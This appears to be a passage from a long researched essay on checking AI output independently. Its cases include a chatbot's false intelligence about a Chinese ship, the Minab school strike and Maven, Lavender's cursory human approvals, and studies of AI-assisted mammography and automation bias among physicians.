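Much about the episode remains unknown. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also did not give the ship's destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). A single source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". A Pentagon official declined to discuss the case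 with Europa Press but said the department was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026).

Many outlets carried the story, but they were retelling CNN's article, so their agreement does not make it more likely to be true. Retelling can also introduce errors. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, an analyst at the special operations command discovered the mistake, but in Schuler's version the analyst made it and other officials discovered it.

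If CNN's account is right, the military caught the error because somebody went back to the original intelligence without a rule requiring it. Schuler notes that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. CNN's sources also described similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

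### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the US military's first assessments, completed within a week, indicated that American forces were responsible. The United States has not officially admitted this. By June, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

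The school had once been part of that base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and, in 2016, a fence between the two parts and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018, the images also showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to Chinese broadcaster CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which summarises American reporting on the Pentagon's investigation.

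An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database's replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

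Checking the target list against that database could not have exposed the false entry, because the list came from the database and both would show the building as a military site. More software reading the same entry would have given the same result. Only information that had reached the military by another route, or someone looking at the place again, could have exposed the error.

Several such sources existed. The school had dozens of photographs of its pupils online and appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Newser. The analyst's 2019 note was in the military's own systems. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that American forces had not checked this target with the Israeli military, which was fighting alongside them. Israel's records might have provided an independent check, but only if they did not come from the same American data.

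The age of the imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that the imagery was seven years old. If that is right, it dated from early 2019 and should already have shown the fence, the separate entrance and the football pitch. Somebody could have recognised the school from these features, so the military also needed people to examine the images it had.

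American procedures do provide for this. Newser mentions a recheck in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and The Decoder describes an optional process, called target vetting, that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting for this site. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on precision warfare, said in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that nobody had rechecked whether the building was still a military target or had civilians inside.

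The number of targets made checking harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The New Arab writes that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. But buildings do not move, so analysts could have done most of the checks on fixed sites earlier. If comparing one site with a recent image and a public map took an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week.

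### What Maven did and what changed

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. Its general use in the war is well documented, but its part in the Minab strike is disputed. Albergotti's March article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blamed human error. According to Newser's summary of the article, the military treated the school as a fixed military site and relies less on AI for such targets.

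Later reports attributed a larger role to the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). CCTV reported that investigators had found excessive reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old images. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, so these accounts don't establish whether the site was in the strike plan because of Maven or would have been included anyway.

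In both versions, the error could have come from the stale entry. A recommendation based on that entry would have been wrong even if Maven had worked perfectly, and a person reading the entry could have made the same mistake.

CCTV's summary also describes a misunderstanding about who was responsible for checking the data. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the strikes, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the data or for identifying flaws in it. If both statements are accurate, some staff were reassured by the absence of warnings even though Palantir did not think it was providing that check.

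According to Keating, Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence.

Whether these changes would have saved the school depends on what data the software can access. If it reviews only the target database, it might flag an old entry for an analyst to check, but it could not detect that the building had become a school. For that, it would need access to recent images, public information, or the tool containing the 2019 note. Some targeting experts have proposed automatic comparisons with services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. That would be a second channel for sites like Minab, because a public map does not take its labels from a military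 database.

### A check that nearly every target passes

A check that uses separate evidence can still be useless if that evidence has little to do with the claim. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 described such a check in an article on Lavender, a system it said the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and another armed group. According to Keating's summary, the article's main finding was that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices despite evidence that up to 10% of them were wrong.

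The magazine relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the person approving a strike on a suspected junior member often spent about 20 seconds on the case, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The reasoning was that these groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

An officer can independently verify that a person is a man, but this hardly tests whether he is a fighter. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people as fighters, 100 of them wrongly, and 95 of those 100 are men. The check removes the five women and passes the other 95 errors. The share of wrong targets falls only from 10% to about 9.5%, yet every case is recorded as checked by a person.

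When this account appeared, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and military orders.

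Such an independent examination would test the claim, if analysts carried it out. The military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they had seen people do, so both accounts could be partly true. To establish what happened, an investigator would need records of what evidence analysts consulted for each target and how often they rejected one. For a system with a known error rate of 10%, a very low rejection rate would be strong evidence that the examinations were not working.

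### Tracing each check to its origin

These cases suggest a way for an organisation to test a check before relying on it. Someone first traces each input behind the model's claim back through its sources to a measurement, an observation or an original document. They then trace the check's inputs in the same way and note everything that appears in both trails. Finally, they ask what the check would show if the claim were wrong.

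| Claim | Possible check | Where the check's evidence comes from | Likely result if the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catalogues disagree about 932 objects | Run the second program | The same list of codes | 932 again |
| The catalogues disagree about 932 objects | Read GCAT's definitions and event catalogue | Sources the software never used | A different number |
| The ship carries nuclear components | Read the finished report | The chatbot's answer | The same claim |
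| The ship carries nuclear components | Read the intelligence on the manifest | The same manifest, without the chatbot | A different cargo, unless the manifest is false |
| The building is a military site | Compare the target list with the database | The same old entry | A match |
| The building is a military site | Look at a recent satellite image | The site itself | A football pitch and a separate entrance |
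| The man is a fighter | Confirm that he is a man | A separate observation | He is a man |

Software makes some of the tracing easy. Rovai could automatically list every definition that his two programs imported from the same file, and he recommends checking each one against its original source. A check that shares items can still be useful, since his second program could have caught a slip in the first, but each shared item needs its own check.

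Databases and written reports are harder to trace because the necessary information may have been lost. Each entry in a target list would need the date someone last looked at the place, as well as the date of the last edit. An intelligence report would need to identify any conclusion that came from a chatbot and name the documents the chatbot used. Hospitals and power plants have the same problem because staff often copy patient records and maintenance logs from one system to another. An engineer who finds the same bearing type recorded in two systems has learned little if someone copied one record from the other.

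The models' comments in Rovai's experiment showed that a description of a check is not reliable evidence of what the check does. He therefore ran their programs on an invented catalogue in which the number of objects of each kind was a different power of two. In a simplified version, the catalogue might contain one exploded object, two collided ones and four docked ones. A program that returns 5 must have counted the exploded and docked objects, because no other combination adds up to 5. Rovai could therefore tell which codes a program was counting without relying on its author's description.

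As a simpler test, engineers at a plant could enter the wrong bearing type in a copy of the maintenance log and see whether any of their checks then disagreed with the model. If none did, they would know that the model and all the checks depended on that entry, and could send someone to read the number stamped on the bearing.

Tracing finds only the sources that people think to look for. Rovai deliberately went back to the documentation for his first correction and still missed a file listed on a page he had already used. Tracing also cannot show how often two checks with separate sources fail on the same difficult cases, so an organisation still has to measure this.

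## How human and machine readings are combined: the evidence from breast screening

Much of the best evidence on combining human and machine readings comes from breast screening, which has many cases, an established standard for comparison, and some way of discovering what both the person and the machine missed. All three are needed to measure how often the two fail on the same cases.

Screening programmes take mammograms, X-rays of the breast, of large numbers of healthy women. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* analyses 122,969 Norwegian examinations, in which radiologists recalled 3.2% of the women for further tests and found cancer in 6.1 per 1,000. Two radiologists read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues,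 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Because programmes already use two readers, researchers can add software to the second reading, or replace one reader with software, and compare the results.

Cancers missed at screening appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. Not all interval cancers are reading errors. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that dense tissue can hide a tumour and that some cancers develop between screenings. In the retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

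### Who sees what, and when

Programmes and researchers have tried five main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the readers see, and when | Who settles a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read separately | Each sees the images without the other's verdict | A senior radiologist or a consensus meeting |
| A person and software read separately | The person sees only the images, and the software's output appears at the consensus meeting | Radiologists who can see every reading |
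| Software marks the image | The reader sees the marks beside the image, sometimes after a first look without them | Usually the reader, who can follow or ignore each mark |
| Software sorts cases into one or two human readings | Readers see a risk score from the start | The single reader in most cases, with the option of a consensus meeting |
| Software alerts after a "normal" verdict | The reader sees an alert only after calling a suspicious mammogram normal | The reader accepts or rejects the alert, and a consensus meeting reviews any case still under suspicion |

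Arbitration settles a disagreement between two checks. In standard double reading, according to *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, the process ends if neither reader sees a reason for a recall, and goes to arbitration if they disagree. In Germany, both readers and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference when the readers disagree. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a Danish programme in which the most experienced radiologist decided after seeing both verdicts, and might have been one of the two original readers.

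Human double reading isn't always independent either. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist routinely sees the first one's assessment before making their own.

### The first detection aids

Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram came into use well before deep learning, with disappointing results. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* summarises a 2008 trial of 28,204 women by Gilbert and colleagues. One reader using CAD found almost as many cancers as two readers (7.02 against 7.06 per 1,000) but recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%). Lång and colleagues cite other studies in which CAD raised false alarms and costs so much that screening programmes could not justify using it.

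Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, 2005) re-examined a British trial of the aid that Strigini and colleagues had modelled. Fifty readers had each judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the aid's marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference to misses or false alarms. Alberdi and colleagues used statistical analysis, further experiments and observations of readers at work, and concluded that the marks' benefits and harms had cancelled out.

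The aid often failed on the same cancers as the readers. Readers who had not seen its marks missed 14% of the cancers that it marked correctly and 57% of those that it did not. The aid failed on a quarter of the cancers and the readers missed 24.7%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have failed in about 6% of readings. Both failed in about 14%, 2.3 times as many. The aid's influence cannot explain this overlap, since the readers worked without it.

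The aid's marks were meant to draw attention to areas that a reader might overlook, but some readers also treated a mark as a reason to recall the woman and the absence of marks as a reason not to. Most mammograms had at least one mark, so an unmarked one was reassuring. Alberdi and colleagues then assembled a new set of cases with many cancers that the aid had missed. Twenty readers using the aid detected 61% of the cancers, while 19 others without it detected 73%. Where the aid had placed no marks at all, readers using it missed 67% of the cancers and the others missed 46%. The two groups had similar experience but were different people, so the aid may not explain the whole gap.

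Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the original trial to find out which readers the aid had helped. They measured each reader's skill without the aid as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. Among the 44 weaker readers, the aid raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. Among the six strongest, it lowered detection of the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points. The aid had correctly marked only four of those 15, so strong readers may have noticed faint signs and then dismissed them when no mark appeared.

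The result for the strongest readers comes from only about 90 readings with the aid and 90 without, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the boundaries between the groups after seeing the data. Some of the six may also have scored well without the aid partly by luck, and so would tend to do worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted this, because skill on their measure was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers a reader detected. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but the analysis shows how the average effect of an aid can be near zero even when the best readers do worse with it.

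### Trials of newer software

The Swedish MASAI trial was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by early 2026, according to *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with software that scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they looked at the images first without the software's marks and then with them.

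*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. The software tags the least suspicious mammograms, 57% of the total, as "normal", and radiologists see the tag in their worklist before they open the case. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it shows an alert only after a radiologist calls the mammogram normal. The alert outlines the suspicious area, and the radiologist can then change the verdict or reject the alert.

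*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital that used software as a separate reader. Two radiologists and the software read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it with all the readings available. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 15,356 German women.

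The table gives each result with the software first and without it second:

| Study | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Workload with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised groups | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.2% and 2.0% in the first 80,000 women | 1.55 and 1.76 | 44% fewer readings |
| PRAIM | Groups formed by radiologists' choices, with statistical adjustment | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% | Left to later follow-up | Not compared directly |
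| ScreenTrustCAD | One radiologist plus software, and two radiologists, on the same women | 4.7 and 4.5 | 2.8% and 2.9% | Design does not allow a comparison | Half the initial readings, 21% more consensus cases |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Two radiologists plus software, and two radiologists, on the same women | 7.5 and 6.8 | 5.5% and 4.5% | Not compared | 61% more consensus cases |

MASAI's figures for cancers found come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with the software (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher), so the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as intended. In both groups, 98.5%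 of women without cancer received a normal result.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. With the software, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Most of the rise therefore came from extra cancers found at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Some of these extra cancers might otherwise have appeared at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of them were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

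The alerts in PRAIM seem to account for much of its gain. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts the software displayed, and 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though each mammogram also had another reader who might have reported some of them.

PRAIM's overall result depends heavily on a statistical correction. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software's viewer, and some used it to read the cases tagged as normal, then switched to another viewer for the rest. This left a higher proportion of cancers in the comparison group. The correction raised the difference between the groups from about 0.5 cancers per 1,000 women to 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and got similar results, but random assignment would have avoided the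 problem.

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus the software found 261, and all three found 269. Using the software's flags alone would have found 246, with about half as many recalls as two radiologists. The software-only result is partly hypothetical because the radiologists who reviewed the software's flags also knew their colleagues' conclusions. Karolinska Institutet (2023) reports that the hospital has had an AI-supported radiologist assess its screening mammograms since June 2023.

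The number of cancers found also doesn't show how dangerous they are. Lehnen and colleagues found ten cancers that only the software had flagged, along with 149 more recalls. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a comparatively low-risk type. The software missed 13 cancers that a radiologist found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Replacing a radiologist with this software could therefore raise the number of cancers found and still delay treatment for some women with aggressive cancers.

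Software that performs well on stored images may also need adjusting when a hospital starts to use it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from the British National Health Service. The software flagged 25% of the cancers that later appeared as interval cancers. When researchers ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they found that the data had shifted and they needed to reset the software's threshold.

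### Whether the human reading stayed independent

A combined reading can find more cancers even if the radiologists rely on the software. In the MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists who knew the software's score to miss fewer cancers in high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. But because every radiologist in the software group knew the score, the trial cannot show what they would have concluded without it.

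Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-alarm rate as a sign that the software had not caused harmful automation bias. The unchanged rate is good evidence that radiologists did not recall many healthy women just because the software had flagged them, but it cannot show whether they overlooked cancers because the score was low. In earlier studies of the same software version, only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. Under MASAI's rules, a single radiologist would read the mammograms of the other 55%, knowing that the software had rated the risk as low or intermediate.

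Among the first 40,000 women in the software group, single readers found 36 cancers that the software had rated below 10. Thirty of these had scores of 8 or 9, and only six were among the 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. If radiologists missed more cancers at low scores and fewer at high ones, total interval cancers could still fall. Researchers could test for this by running the software on the control group's mammograms and comparing interval cancers at each score.

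PRAIM allows a rough comparison between radiologists who could see the software's results and those who could not, because the software analysed every mammogram but displayed the results only in its own viewer. Radiologists in the software group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. Those in the comparison group found 25 among the 107,164 mammograms that the software had classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000.

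The lower rate could mean that the tag made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. But they sent about 5% of the mammograms classed as normal to a consensus conference in both groups, which suggests that they were still looking for problems. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers, or to the way radiologists chose their viewer.

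In PRAIM, radiologists record a verdict before they see an alert, so the alert cannot influence that verdict. The protection is only partial, because they have already seen the worklist, where a missing tag means that the software did not classify the mammogram as clearly normal.

ScreenTrustCAD and the study by Lehnen and colleagues kept the initial readings separate, but the software and radiologists could still miss the same difficult cancers. In ScreenTrustCAD, the software flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and missed 23 that at least one radiologist flagged. The software and at least one radiologist both flagged the other 227. If the software's misses were independent of the radiologists', all three readers would have missed only about two more cancers (19 × 23 / 227).

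The researchers could not count cancers that all three readings missed, because women with three normal readings did not have a biopsy. At the interval-cancer rate in MASAI's software group, about 86 women in a population of this size would develop an interval cancer. If even a tenth of those cancers were visible on the mammogram, all three readings would have missed about nine, over four times as many as expected if the readings were independent. This estimate is rough, partly because it would include cancers that a reader had flagged and the consensus discussion had then dismissed.

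### When arbitration overrules a correct reading

A correct reading helps the patient only if it survives arbitration. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, examined what happened when only one of the three readers had flagged a mammogram:

| Only reader to flag the case | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
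| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| The software | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |

In both rows, two of the three readers had seen nothing suspicious. Yet the radiologists in the consensus discussion were three times as likely to recall the woman if the one flag came from a colleague rather than the software. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) suggested that knowing two colleagues had found nothing made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the software's flag.

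The high share of cancers among the 86 women does not prove that the discussions dismissed many other cancers. Radiologists who recalled only the most suspicious cases would often find cancer even if all 1,800 women they did not recall were healthy. If they had recalled women flagged by the software as often as women flagged by a lone radiologist, they would have recalled about 182 more. Six cancers among those 182 women would have matched the share found among women recalled after a lone radiologist's flag. Dembrower and colleagues planned a follow-up to look for interval cancers among the dismissed cases.

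Radiologists also overruled the software often in the other large studies. In PRAIM, they rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer. In MASAI, the researchers told radiologists to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the software was obviously wrong. Among the first 40,000 women in the software group, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 in this category, and 136 of those 189 had cancer.

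*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms with known outcomes, which made it possible to identify wrong dismissals. Four radiologists each read mammograms from 220 women after a first reader, either another radiologist or software, had marked them. In 1,760 readings of individual breasts and patients' images, these second readers dismissed 13 correct detections, all made by the software. In six of these cases, they did not know whether a person or a program had made the marks, so distrust of software cannot be the whole explanation. Most of the cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, and Sossavi and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms or badly sized boxes may also have contributed.

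The second readers were better at correcting the software's mistakes than their colleagues'. After a wrong first reading, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from software. Telling the second readers the source of the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But when the first reader had missed a cancer, the second readers found it in only 20 of 52 readings. The set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so these rates may differ in practice.

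Screening programmes can also change who reviews a case that only the software has flagged. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, used software as an additional reader in Hungary. When it flagged a mammogram that both radiologists had passed, a third radiologist reviewed the case instead of a consensus meeting. This process could detect 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. It prevents the two original readers from overruling the flag in a discussion, although the reviewer can still infer that neither of them found anything suspicious.

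A screening programme can check its arbitration by recording each dismissed flag and whether a radiologist or the software raised it, then linking these records to later diagnoses. If cancer follows dismissed software flags more often than dismissed human ones, the programme's radiologists should recall more of the women whom only the software flagged.

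## Why people with good evidence of their own still follow the machine

Radiologists in the screening studies sometimes dismissed correct flags from software. In other experiments, physicians gave up their own correct judgments because an AI disagreed, even when they had the evidence and the training to interpret it. A common remedy is cognitive forcing, which requires people to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found that cognitive forcing did not protect physicians when an AI malfunctioned.

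### A heart-sound test with a failing AI

The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. They were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents (who practise under supervision) and 11 more experienced physicians. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

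Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and change their own.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the group that judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, initial answers did not get significantly worse, so the participants could still classify the recordings. Their final answers got worse because they changed correct answers after seeing the AI's. In the last three blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working unaided. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

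Judging before seeing the AI's answer made no overall difference to accuracy. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who had seen the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time.

It is less certain that judging first did harm. The difference in how the two groups' accuracy changed over the four blocks was statistically significant, but each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in the last block, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 27 points worse for judging first to 2 points better.

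### Working out who is wrong

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the first answers had dropped significantly by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. This difference in timing is weak evidence, because by the end participants' final confidence and their trust had both fallen by just under 0.4 points on five-point scales.

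Doubting themselves would have been understandable, because the procedure never revealed the right answers. Until the mismatched pictures appeared, the only sign of the AI's decline was that it disagreed with participants more often. When there are two possible answers, a disagreement proves that either the person or the AI is wrong but doesn't show which. Suppose, for illustration, that a participant is right 80% of the time unaided and that the AI's errors are independent of the participant's:

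| AI's accuracy | Disagreements expected in ten recordings | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as announced) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

If the AI were as accurate as the researchers had said, this participant should usually defer to it. Once its accuracy falls below the participant's own 80%, deferring does more harm than good. Participants could in principle have noticed the growing number of disagreements, but they would have had to keep count and then decide whether the AI had become worse or the recordings had become harder.

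The experiment also differed from ordinary practice. Physicians normally know more about a patient than one sound, and a real AI might fail more gradually or only on some patients. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have influenced the trend. Because the AI's total failure and the mismatched pictures came in the same block, the researchers could not separate their effects.

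### Other experiments on order

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two orders, with an AI that usually helped. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. They listed possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, and chose a final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The 3-point difference in final scores could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

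The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87%. An arrangement that made physicians follow it more closely would therefore tend to raise their scores, whether or not they had examined its reasoning. The trial gives good evidence about working with an AI that is better than its users, but little evidence about whether they would notice if it failed.

When physicians judged first, the AI also became less independent, because they pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had. Everett and colleagues found that the physician's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when its instructions were to disregard them. A hospital could avoid this by sending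 the AI the case without the physician's answer.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnose skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an account by Xu's university department, people who saw the AI's answer first were more likely to defer to it, as supporters of cognitive forcing expect. This was true even of physicians, although wrong advice did not lower their accuracy overall.

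Seeing the AI's answer first may generally make people defer to it more, which raises their accuracy if the AI is better than they are and lowers it if the AI is worse. This would explain the findings of Xu and of Everett, but not the last block of the heart-sound test, where people who saw a wrong answer first did better. That result may be due to chance, or participants may have given more weight to whatever came last, which was the recording for those who saw the AI's answer first and the AI's answer for the others.

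In both the heart-sound test and Everett's trial, people who judged first could still change their answers. Cognitive forcing protected the first answer, but the heart-sound participants lost the benefit when they revised it. Judging first can also make people too attached to their own answers. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), clinicians who had listed possible diagnoses unaided tended to stick to their lists after seeing suggestions from AMIE, a medical language model. AMIE was more accurate than they were.

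### Experiments with planted errors

To find out how people respond when a machine is wrong, researchers usually have to supply the errors, because a good system makes too few. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) chose mammograms on which a detection aid had actually failed. Readers with the aid missed more cancers than readers without it, especially where the aid had made no marks.

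All the readers with the aid had used it in the original trial. In the new set it missed two-thirds of the cancers, a far larger share than before, and many readers did not notice. Of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the aid had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, some of them wrong, and said that the suggestions came from an AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the results by experience. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy dropped from 82% to 46%.

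Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison readings made without suggestions, so these figures do not show how many of the errors radiologists would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* includes such a comparison. Physicians who saw an AI's wrong diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for physicians who had not seen it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the errors that seem to come from following the AI may therefore have happened without it.

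*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares how nine readers checked 20 brain scans for bulges in the arteries, with and without an AI's marks. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, the least experienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings under both conditions. The numbers are small, but the same readers saw the same scans both times, so the marks probably caused much of the change.

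Training people to question AI may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 test by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

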